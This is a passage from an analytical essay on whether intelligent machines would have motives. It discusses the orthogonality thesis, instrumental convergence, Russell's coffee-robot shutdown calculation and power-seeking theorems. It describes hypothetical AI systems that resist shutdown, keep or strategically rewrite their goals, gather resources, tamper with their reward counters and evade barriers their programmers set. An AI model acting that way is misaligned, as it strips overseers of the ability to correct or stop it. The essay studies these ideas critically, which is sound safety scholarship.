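- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
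- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen reference computer.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
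- Σ (sigma) is the instruction to add up the weighted rewards for every environment in E.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

A toy case with only three environments, whose complexities are one, two and three bits, shows how the sum works.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
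| Third | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

The specialist is perfect in the first environment and useless in the others, so it scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. The generalist is mediocre in all three and scores 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.525, narrowly beating the specialist. A specialist that was perfect only in the third environment would score just 0.125. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked in the past. Deep Blue can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment and so has a small weight.

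Breadth is therefore part of this definition, but how much it counts depends on the weights. If the generalist scored 0.55 in each environment, its total would be about 0.48 and the specialist would score higher. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is using it. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers but gives 58 as the next one, and an intelligence test would mark that answer wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition. Without it, we would need another reason to give simple environments the most weight.

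The breadth in the formula also differs somewhat from what the critics meant by "well-rounded". They had in mind the range of things that people do, whereas E contains every computable environment, including countless that no person would ever care about. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. Nobody can check this, because no program can calculate K exactly for every environment.

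Legg and Hutter's definition only partly includes independence. The agent chooses every action itself, which corresponds to finishing a task without help. But the formula covers only the agent's inputs and outputs, and Legg and Hutter allow the agent π to be anything, even a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. The formula also has no term for instructions, so disobeying them affects an agent's score only through the reward.

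Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does not include self-motivation. The agent always tries to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it. They considered building a goal into each agent but rejected this because each agent would then have only one goal. They compare their approach to training a dog. In a narrow sense the dog always has the same goal, more treats, but the trainer decides whether it must sit or roll over to get them. They accept that something could perhaps be intelligent without any objective, but say nobody could observe that intelligence and it would have no practical effect.

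Other definitions also leave motives out. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures the computing capacity that lets a system achieve goals, without requiring anyone to specify a goal. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser and Goertzel nearly agreed on a definition, though they disagreed about much else. Goertzel described intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, preferred "efficient cross-domain optimization", which includes breadth in the definition. Both treated the goal as separate from the ability to reach it.

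### Reason and desire

The separation goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Two people may both correctly believe that it is raining and that an umbrella would keep them dry, but the one who dislikes getting wet takes an umbrella, while the one who enjoys the rain leaves it at home.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) applied this kind of separation to machines. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could have almost any final goal, at least in principle. A superintelligence might care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi or making as many paperclips as possible.

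The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold complicated motives, and a highly intelligent system that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom thinks Hume's theory supports the thesis, but he doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire might override them, or a very intelligent machine might never acquire them. He also distinguishes intelligence from a broader notion of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and so prefers agony on a Tuesday to a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit called this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but he points out that the man could still be excellent at planning.

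The orthogonality thesis supports one claim made by the critics of 2011, that no particular motive follows from intelligence. This does not imply that an intelligent machine would have no motives, although some critics conclude that it does. Similarly, you can't infer a person's surname from their height, but tall people still have surnames.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis describes agents that already have a final goal, so it does not establish whether a given machine will have one. It also does not establish which goals are common, and Bostrom notes that a logically possible combination of intelligence and goals may still be very hard to build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis to argue that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power. Intelligence alone is therefore no reason for either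 reassurance or alarm. To predict what intelligent agents would do, Bostrom adds a second thesis, instrumental convergence.

### Would a wise machine keep a foolish goal?

Many people find it hard to believe that a superintelligence would spend its time making paperclips. Goertzel separated goals from intelligence in his own work, but he still thought that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be a "stupid" goal, somehow out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser replied that the goal was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals, so we should expect Goertzel to find it stupid whether or not anyone else would.

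Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard case for danger from AI uses "intelligence" in two different senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Here, they say, "intelligence" means general intelligence, which includes everything the human mind can do. The second premise is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, and here the word means only skill at reaching a given goal. A machine with general intelligence could also think about ethics, so it could consider whether its goal was worth pursuing. They give the example of a superintelligent program that plays the board game Go. If it can work out that it cannot win once someone has switched it off, they see no reason why it could not also work out that killing people is bad.

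If Müller and Cannon are right, a machine that was good at everything would also have a form of self-motivation. It would be good at moral reasoning, so it might replace the goal it was given with a better one.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the standard case, whose first premise he traces to Turing's remark in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. He accepts that a superintelligence could think about its final goal, but doubts that it would change that goal. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might consider whether to protect ecosystems instead. It would need some standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has so far is the number of paperclips. Keeping the old goal would almost always lead to more of them. Likewise, the Go program can consider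 whether killing everyone would be bad, but if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the answer may be no.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a brilliant machine could not rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did switch to ecosystems, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, and must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along. This answer rules out counterexamples by definition, because any machine that switches to a worthier goal is taken to have had a different goal all along. The argument is therefore informative about a machine with one fixed goal that governs everything it does, but it gives no evidence about whether anyone will build such a machine. Häggström himself says it is debatable whether humans have final goals.

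A better reply to Müller and Cannon is that understanding morality is not the same as caring about it. Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and have no wish to act on them. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning, so a machine could have all the breadth that Müller and Cannon describe and still have no motivation to act morally.

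Some philosophers deny that this is possible. Moral realists believe that there are objective moral truths, and moral internalists believe that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right is motivated to do it. In a 2018 paper, Häggström argued that if both views are true, and we can know the moral truths, then a superintelligence would have to be moral. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65% accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

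Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would say only that the machine had not meant it, but that verdict would not have prevented the deaths.

### Changing one's own goals

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, thinks that a general AI may well revise its final goal. He distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it can work without human guidance, while philosophers since Kant have used the word for the ability to decide one's own goals or principles. Totschnig calls the latter full autonomy. The critics of 2011 denied that AI would have something close to this when they said it would not be self-motivated.

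His first argument is that an agent's understanding of its goal depends on its understanding of the world. A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible could use up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. It would have to decide whether the objects it made would still be paperclips after that, and its makers cannot predict what it would decide. More precise wording doesn't remove the difficulty, because even the definition of a metre depends on terms such as "light" and "vacuum", and thus on scientific theories that might be wrong. If an earlier scientist had left us a goal that mentioned phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things give off, we would hardly know how to carry it out.

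This argument is persuasive as a claim about meaning, and it gives developers a reason to doubt that a goal they write down today will lead to the behaviour they had in mind. Some of Totschnig's opponents had already accepted part of it, and Bostrom had written that an AI might go through the equivalent of scientific revolutions. But an agent that reinterprets an instruction is still trying to follow it. Similarly, a judge who decides how an old law applies to electric scooters is interpreting the law rather than writing a new one, although the two can be hard to tell apart.

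Totschnig's second argument is that a general AI would understand what goals are and would know that a goal has force only if some value or principle supports it. It would therefore, he says, adopt only goals it considered valid. He thinks this holds whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will. He concludes that we need not fear a paperclip machine, but also that we cannot hope for a superintelligent servant.

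This argument assumes that reason alone can motivate, which Hume denied. A machine might know that people want reasons for their goals, yet have no desire to find reasons for its own. Totschnig needs an agent that cares about having valid goals, and that care is a motive, which would need a source of its own. The Ethics Blog (2022) also objects that Totschnig accuses others of picturing future AI as a more powerful version of today's programs, while his own self-critical machine looks like a thoughtful human.

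A machine might also change its goal for a reason that requires no wisdom. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip-making machine whose programmers are likely to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it could do so safely. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and lets them inspect the result. It does this because it expects to make more paperclips than if they switched it off.

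Changing its goal benefits the machine only if other agents can harm or help it and can see at least part of that goal. Miller and colleagues think that a machine far stronger than everyone else would keep its original goal, while one among many equally strong rivals might give up almost all of it. They therefore distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis, on which intelligence and goals combine freely in any environment, from a weak one, on which each combination is possible in some environment. Their examples count against only the strong thesis. The examples are also a clear case of self-motivation in an artificial agent, since neither the programmers nor any user supplied the new goal.

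All these arguments start with an agent that already has a goal and high intelligence, and concern whether the two are compatible. How the agent acquired them might matter too. Heylighen considers the paperclip story unrealistic because organisms learn what they need to know to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is full of values. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to notice what is morally relevant may be closely connected to learning to notice what is relevant in general. If so, developers might find it hard to produce great intelligence without some moral sensitivity.

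Dung replies that current methods seem to separate the two. In reinforcement learning, developers can choose almost any reward, and the system can become excellent at earning it. For example, some programs that play video games have learned to collect points very competently by going in circles forever. But these tasks were narrow, and Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to do a wide range of complex real-world tasks with just any reward. If they could not, breadth would limit the goals a superintelligence could have, because of how people train machines rather than what "intelligence" means.

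### Real motives and apparent ones

The philosopher John Searle rejected the whole discussion because he believed computers have no minds. In his review of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that a machine could have a malicious motive only if it were conscious, and that computers are not conscious. He wrote that they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and that people design them to behave as if they did. He denied that Deep Blue had played chess, because it did not know that it was playing.

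Searle's position is more extreme than that of the 2011 critics. They imagined a machine that was intelligent but unmotivated, whereas Searle thought it would be neither intelligent nor motivated. If he is right, a computer cannot literally be superintelligent, though one could still outperform us at everything while only seeming intelligent.

In 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published a response titled *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. It asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue. Someone in that position would want to know which outcomes the computer tends to bring about and how well it does so, and would not care whether it was "really" playing chess. MIRI also mentions the financial firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes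 in 2012 because of faulty trading software. Nobody supposes that the software was malicious or conscious.

This response works well against the claim that unconscious machines cannot be dangerous. It also makes self-motivation easier to study, since we can look for a system's goals in its behavior. MIRI adds that we do not understand consciousness well enough to be sure that a machine could match our planning without it. If matching our planning requires consciousness, a machine that did so would be conscious, and Searle's argument would not apply to it.

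But MIRI's examples do not show that a machine would act unprompted. Once someone starts a game, Deep Blue steers it towards checkmate, but it does nothing between games.

### Intelligence that does nothing

Before the dispute of 2011, the MIT neuroscientist Ed Boyden had raised this problem in *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009). He argued that people who predict an intelligence explosion think too much about intelligence and too little about motivation. In his view, having an effect on the world also requires pursuing a goal persistently despite obstacles. He found it just as plausible that a superintelligence would resemble Marvin, the robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* who has an enormous mind but mostly sits around and complains. It might calculate that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, decide that inventing a smarter machine is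 pointless, and play video games instead.

Boyden also argued that a more intelligent being can imagine more possible actions and may find it harder to choose among them. Its motives may also go wrong, as they do in people with addictions, who get the satisfaction without the thing it was meant to reward. He therefore thought that designers would have to build in "motivation amplification", so that each machine wanted to build a better one and passed that desire on.

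He compared the alternative to a fixed point in mathematics, a value that an operation leaves unchanged. If you set a calculator to radians and keep pressing the cosine key, the display settles at about 0.739 whatever number you start with. A society of very clever machines might similarly settle into watching videos forever.

Boyden's lazy machines have more motives than they seem to. A machine that would rather play video games than design its successor has a preference, and Marvin plainly dislikes his life. A machine with no motives would not get bored or despair, and it would not object to designing a successor if asked.

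Chalmers, a leading defender of the idea of an intelligence explosion, allows for Boyden's problem in *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his own argument for such an explosion. He argues that machines far more intelligent than us will arrive within centuries unless obstacles, which he calls defeaters, prevent intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Some defeaters are external, such as catastrophes or a lack of resources. Others are motivational, where the systems are not interested in building successors or decide against it. He therefore does not claim that intelligence itself provides the motivation to build them.

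As an invented example, suppose each generation of machines inherits only nine-tenths of the previous generation's drive to build a successor. After ten generations, about a third of the original drive would be left, and after twenty, about an eighth. Without Boyden's amplification, the process would gradually stop unless people renewed the drive by giving each generation the same instruction.

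## Formal theory of what goal-directed agents would do

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, preserve their goals and gather resources. He argued that almost any goal would give a machine the drive to improve itself, whereas Boyden later thought designers would have to supply it. Bostrom later called Omohundro's idea instrumental convergence. It is the main Singularitarian explanation of how a machine could become self-motivated without anyone intending it.

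### The chess robot

In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro used the deliberately harmless example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If its owner switches it off, it will play no more chess, so it has a reason to stop the owner. It also has a reason to get more computing power, which would improve its game, and to copy itself, because the copies could play more games than it can alone. Like Häggström's paperclip machine, it has a reason to keep its goal. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot resists an attempt to make it also play draughts.

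The robot doesn't need to fear death to do any of this. Bostrom therefore thinks the word "drive" is misleading, because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would call that a drive. Bostrom also thinks that, for software, keeping its goal may matter more than survival. A chess program that could copy itself might have no reason to stop someone from deleting the original, as long as the copy went on playing.

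Omohundro allowed for exceptions. A robot whose goal is to turn itself off has no reason to stay on, although Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, considers such goals irrelevant to most real systems. A system that had run out of money might accept payment from a marketer to start promoting his products. And if a robot's goal is to raise the number of wins in its internal record, it can change the number without ever playing. Omohundro compared this to the laboratory rats that ignored food and pressed a lever wired to their pleasure centres. He thought designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal as something that happens in the world.

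### Can a program resist an off switch?

In January 2011, a few months before the dispute over Stross's essay, Anissimov quoted the chess robot in a blog post. The programmer Greg Fish replied in *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (2011) that a robot stops when someone flips a switch, unless a programmer has told it how to avoid that. To resist, Fish argued, it would have to change settings in its BIOS, the basic software that starts a computer. But the robot's learning all happens in the application layer, where programs can reach the hardware only through other software. It wouldn't know that the BIOS settings existed unless someone told it. Fish said he would be "a lot more afraid of the programmer than of the robot".

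Anissimov seems to have answered in the comments, since Fish addressed an unsigned questioner there as Michael. The questioner asked whether AIs would never become independent agents, even in a million years. He then supposed that he and his friends had deliberately built a machine that could conquer everyone, and asked whether it could exist. Fish said he couldn't judge a machine without knowing its original purpose and how it worked. The questioner's example was a poor defence of Omohundro, who claimed that a robot would resist even if nobody had built it to.

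Fish got a better answer on LessWrong, a forum popular with Singularitarians, where he posted as GregFish. He had suggested that programmers could simply forbid whatever they didn't want a machine to do. A reader replied, in a version of Wiener's argument, that if a bug in Fish's program erased his hard drive, the program would be doing exactly what he had told it to do. The more freely a program devises its own strategies, the harder it is for the programmer to know what he has told it to do. Fish eventually agreed that "any AI can get out of control" and said that his concern was how to manage it.

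Chess programs show why Fish's original objection is too strong. A program may sacrifice its queen on move 23 although no line of its code mentions that move. It searches through possible moves and picks the one that leads to the best position. If the possible moves included disabling a switch, a program could find that move the same way.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) uses the example of an ordinary chess program to make a general objection to such drives. The program's goal has meaning only within the space of chess positions that its makers defined, so no amount of computing power would lead it to act outside that space. This is right about Deep Blue, which could only have become better at chess. The objection is much weaker for an agent that can run any command on a computer, because the agent's possible actions may include changing the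 settings Fish described.

Omohundro's argument needs an agent that can affect its own survival and knows enough to see how. He assumed a good deal of both ability and knowledge. He expected the robot to treat any barriers programmers put around its code as problems to solve. If they gave it a revulsion to changing itself, he thought it might build another machine to do the work. That may be true of a superintelligence, but a weaker system might try and fail, or never notice the barriers.

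### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell reduced the argument to a small calculation in September 2019, in a Facebook exchange about LeCun's article with Zador, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the robot would have to press the button to maximise its reward, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a desire for power.

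Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that the person will switch it off first. The robot can prevent this, but the effort and any other losses would total *c*.

- If the robot leaves the person alone, it can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.
- If it prevents the shutdown, it is sure to deliver the coffee and gets 1 − *c*.

The robot does better by preventing the shutdown when 1 − *c* is more than 0.9, that is, when *c* is below 0.1. Russell's version has no penalty for prevention, so any chance of a shutdown is enough reason to prevent it. The threshold for *c* rises with the size of the job. If the shutdown would stop the robot from fetching ten coffees instead of one, the robot does better by preventing it whenever *c* is below 1.

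Suppose the robot also values compliance and gets a reward *s* if the person switches it off. Leaving the person alone is then worth 0.9 + 0.1*s*, so preventing the switch-off is worth more only when *c* is below 0.1 × (1 − *s*).

| Reward for accepting shutdown (*s*) | Value of leaving the person alone | Prevention pays when *c* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 (never) |
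| 2 | 1.10 | never |

With *s* = 1, the robot has no reason to resist. But with *s* = 2, it gets more from a shutdown than from delivering the coffee, so it has a reason to annoy the person until he reaches for the switch. Designers could avoid this problem by instead subtracting at least 0.1 whenever the robot interferes with the switch. But they would have to specify what counts as interfering, and the robot might find something they had left out, such as locking the kitchen door.

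Suppose instead that the coffee is three steps away and a short-sighted robot considers only the reward from its next step. Preventing the shutdown reduces that reward by *c* and brings no coffee in that step, so the robot never does it if *c* is above zero. It also has no reason to walk to the kitchen if walking reduces its reward at all. A less short-sighted robot might halve the value of a reward for each step of delay. Coffee three steps away is then worth 0.125, and the robot gains by preventing the shutdown when *c* is below 0.0125. Looking less far ahead weakens the reason to resist shutdown and equally weakens the reason to do any long task.

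LeCun accepted the logic but denied that it mattered. He said that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to preserve itself. The calculation gives the same result, but only for a robot with a single errand. He also thought that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that people could add new terms to the goal whenever problems appeared. As a last resort, he said, they could attack the machine physically or build a second one to neutralise it.

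Russell answered that people give machines the wrong goals all the time. He took LeCun's remark that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier as proof that a powerful system had been pursuing the wrong objective. LeCun could fairly say that Facebook had changed the objective, but its software did nothing to resist the change, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would. A reader quoted in *Debate between Yann Le Cunn, Stuart Russell and more* said that LeCun's safeguards resemble existing AI safety research, such as work on agents with limited tasks and on agents that accept correction, and that all of them are harder than they look.

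LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones, and again cited orangutans as evidence. In Russell's example, though, the strength of an instrumental goal depends on how much the agent would lose by failing at it. The robot will sacrifice up to 0.1 coffees to stay on because a shutdown would lose it that much on average, and it would sacrifice far more to protect a larger goal. Orangutans may simply gain little from dominating one another.

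Zador's objection was about *c*. A robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect them, so killing would rarely be the best plan. He added that an all-powerful robot could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador gave a good reason to expect less violence, but the robot in his alternative still protects itself from being switched off.

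### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The AI researcher Alexander Turner was trying to prove instrumental convergence when the Facebook debate began. In his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he complains that both sides were confused. He says they should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given the environment and our beliefs about the agent's goal. He agrees with LeCun and Zador that people choose the goal, so someone has to explain why that goal would reward seeking power.

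*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) describes an agent and its world as a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent's action in each state determines how likely each state is to come next. Each state has a reward, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward over an endless future, with later rewards usually counting for less.

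In a toy example, a robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, it shuts down for good. If it turns right, it reaches a hallway and can enter either a library or a garden, where it then stays for good. Suppose its reward depends only on where it ends up, and we assign three different rewards at random to shutdown, the library and the garden. Shutdown gets the highest reward one time in three, so turning right is best two times in three. If the hallway led to nine rooms, turning right would be best nine times in ten.

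Turner and colleagues studied environments with certain symmetries, where one choice leaves open the equivalent of everything another choice does, and more. They proved that most reward functions favour the choice that leaves more open. They define "most" by taking any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. At least as many of the shuffled versions favour having more options as favour having fewer. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with a single option, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

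We can infer only a limited amount about real machines from this theorem, because it concerns the best possible policy for a given reward function, and a trained system may have learned something else. The theorem also counts every possible reward function, while developers deliberately choose a few, so what is true of most reward functions may not be true of the ones they choose. We would need to know how training selects goals before we could use the share of reward functions that favor avoiding shutdown to estimate the probability that a particular machine will resist it.

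### How much the theory predicts

Several philosophers have argued that such theorems support fears about AI less than people think. David Thorstad examined the main ones in 2024 and concluded that they do not establish the claims made for them. In the same year, Dmitri Gallow asked what rational agents would do if their desires were chosen at random. He found that they would lean towards keeping their desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, though a particular agent may act against these biases. He found no similar bias towards several other goals on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. Gallow also warned that defining power as the ability to achieve one's ends without sacrificing anything makes it true by definition that every agent has a use for power.

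In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney tries to defend what is right in the idea that they would. He notes that the earlier theorems depend on special assumptions about rewards and environments. One, for example, assumes that the world is divided into separate regions and that resources in each grow according to set rules. Tarsney uses a more general model, a decision tree in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to an outcome. A utility function gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected value.

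Since we don't know the agent's goal, Tarsney draws its utility function at random. The draw treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and almost certainly produces an agent that cares about something. On his simplest definition, an agent has more power if it can bring about everything it could before and something else as well. He proves that an agent with a random utility function is more likely than not to choose more power in this sense.

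To see why it isn't certain, imagine two restaurants, one serving only pasta and the other serving pasta and curry. Half the diners prefer curry and go to the second restaurant. The other half prefer pasta, which both restaurants serve, so they toss a coin. Three-quarters of the diners end up at the restaurant with the longer menu.

Tarsney gets a stronger result for resources that help with any goal, as money or computing power might. A random agent will almost certainly choose to have more of such a resource, and will accept some sacrifice or risk to get it. He also argues that survival counts as power, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, and it usually has other options.

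But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and the theory may make no prediction about them. A simplified version of Tarsney's proof has four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets the agent raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. A fussy agent values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, while an easygoing agent values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1.

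| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Fussy agent's expected utility | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Easygoing agent's expected utility | 1 | 5/6 |

The fussy agent chooses B because it wants the power to bring about its favourite outcome, while the easygoing agent chooses A because it wants the power to avoid the one bad outcome. Unless we know which kind is more common, we can't say which option a random agent would probably choose. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will do.

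The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer if the agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could serve its goal better, whatever the goal is. Near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. If future AI systems have many rivals, as people do now, seeking power will carry risks and close off other options, and the theory will be much less informative about them. The theory is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of a superintelligence far stronger than everyone else, and less useful for the machines that would come before it.

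Tarsney's agents also care only about outcomes. A real agent might be averse to seizing power, just as many people would refuse to steal even if they were sure they wouldn't be caught. Tarsney thinks that if we know nothing about an agent, we should consider such an aversion no more likely than an attraction to power, so on balance agents might still lean towards power. But developers know something about their agents and can try to train them to be averse to seizing power.

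### Must a capable agent maximise something?

Russell, Turner and Tarsney all assume an agent that maximises expected reward or utility. Omohundro thought that AI systems would come to behave this way even if nobody designed them to. In his talk, he imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each move costs $100, this person will pay $300 to end up back where they started, and will then repeat the cycle.

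A theorem that goes back to von Neumann says that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro adds that rivals can exploit an agent that doesn't behave this way. Competition in markets and in nature removes only the weaknesses that rivals have already found. But a self-improving AI, Omohundro argued, would look for all its weaknesses and remove them where this didn't take too many resources, so it would become more and more like the rational agent of economics.

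Tarsney is sceptical of this argument, and cites work by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. One disputed condition is completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Many people don't meet it. Someone might have no preference between a job as a violinist and a job as a vet, and still have none if the violinist job came with a £100 bonus. If they valued the two jobs exactly equally, the bonus would make them prefer the violinist job.

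Such a person could be exploited through a series of trades. They might swap the violinist's job with the bonus for the vet's job, and then swap that for the violinist's job without the bonus, which would leave them £100 worse off. Thornley points out that they can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. Once they have given up the job with the bonus, they would refuse the same job without it. This rule prevents anyone from exploiting them in this way, even though no utility function describes their preferences. Omohundro was right that a capable agent would avoid wasting money, but it can do so without maximising anything.

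Saying that a machine acts "as if" it maximises a utility function also implies less about its behaviour than it seems to. We can describe a robot that only twitches as maximising a function that gives 1 to exactly that pattern of twitching and 0 to everything else. We could invent a similar function for any behaviour, including that of a robot that shuts down when asked. To predict that a machine will guard its off switch, we need to know that it aims for some result in the world that a shutdown would prevent, such as a cup of coffee.

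### Where the first goal comes from

Omohundro assumes a goal from the start, because he defines an intelligent system as one that acts to accomplish some goal. Russell gives his robot a reward for coffee. Tarsney assigns zero probability to a utility function that values all outcomes equally, since a system with one would in effect have no final goals. These assumptions are reasonable for a theory of agents, but they mean that the theorems only derive further goals from a first one and cannot show that intelligence supplies the first.

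Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains the dependence with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which something is necessary only if a certain end is to be achieved. A saw must be made of something hard if it is to cut wood, but nothing requires there to be a saw. Fourie argues that AI systems likewise get their ends from outside, through design, training and use. If a system has long enough to pursue one of these ends, staying in operation may become necessary. He thinks unplanned interactions between training, users' requests and the surrounding software can also produce similar behaviour.

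The critics of 2011 could therefore accept everything Omohundro and Turner derived and still consistently imagine a superintelligence that never acts unprompted, as long as it had no lasting goal. But they could not safely assume that a machine would stay passive once it had an ordinary task. If the coffee robot's owner changes his mind and reaches for the switch, and the robot blocks his hand so it can finish the earlier order, it is acting outside its instructions and pursuing a goal he no longer has.

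Tarsney considers it an open question whether a sufficiently capable AI system has to be an agent. He expects people to build agents anyway, because a system that can carry out complex plans by itself can replace human labour and may be worth an enormous amount of money.

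## Tests of breadth across many abilities

A machine might have any goal, or none, and still be good at only a few things. In 2011, the sceptics Robin Hanson and Alex Knapp had different reasons to doubt that AI would be well-rounded. Hanson doubted that "intelligence" names a single thing that anyone could increase. Knapp thought that computers were good at particular kinds of thinking and worked best alongside people. Researchers have since given hundreds of AI systems the same tests, so we can check both arguments against evidence.

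### Intelligence and "betterness"

In June 2011 Hanson published "The Betterness Explosion", a blog post about an imaginary person who discovers a general theory of how to make things better. This person uses the theory to improve themselves, which makes them better at self-improvement, and soon they can improve everything. Nobody expects this to happen, because what makes a cup of tea better has almost nothing in common with what makes a car better. Hanson thought "intelligence" was a similar word, meaning average ability across many mental tasks. An engineer can't work on an average directly, only on the abilities that go into it, just as a school raises its average exam mark by teaching pupils more French or chemistry.

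One of Hanson's readers objected that the comparison was unfair because good tea and good cars plainly share no mechanism, whereas many kinds of intelligent behaviour might share one, and improving it would improve them all. Hanson replied that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be pretty much a comprehensive theory of betterness, and that such theories can exist but are unlikely to add great power.

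After debating Yudkowsky in person, Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's reasons for believing that powerful insights into thinking in general remain undiscovered. The summary is reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). One reason is that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Another is that humans completely outcompeted chimpanzees, their close relatives.

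Hanson answered that human abilities could be correlated without a common mechanism. If people who are good with words tend to marry people who are good with numbers, their children may inherit both talents even if the talents have separate causes. One skill can also help with another, as reading helps a child learn mathematics. He thought the main human advantage over chimpanzees was culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned, so each generation started with more knowledge than the last, while most of what a chimpanzee learns is lost when it dies.

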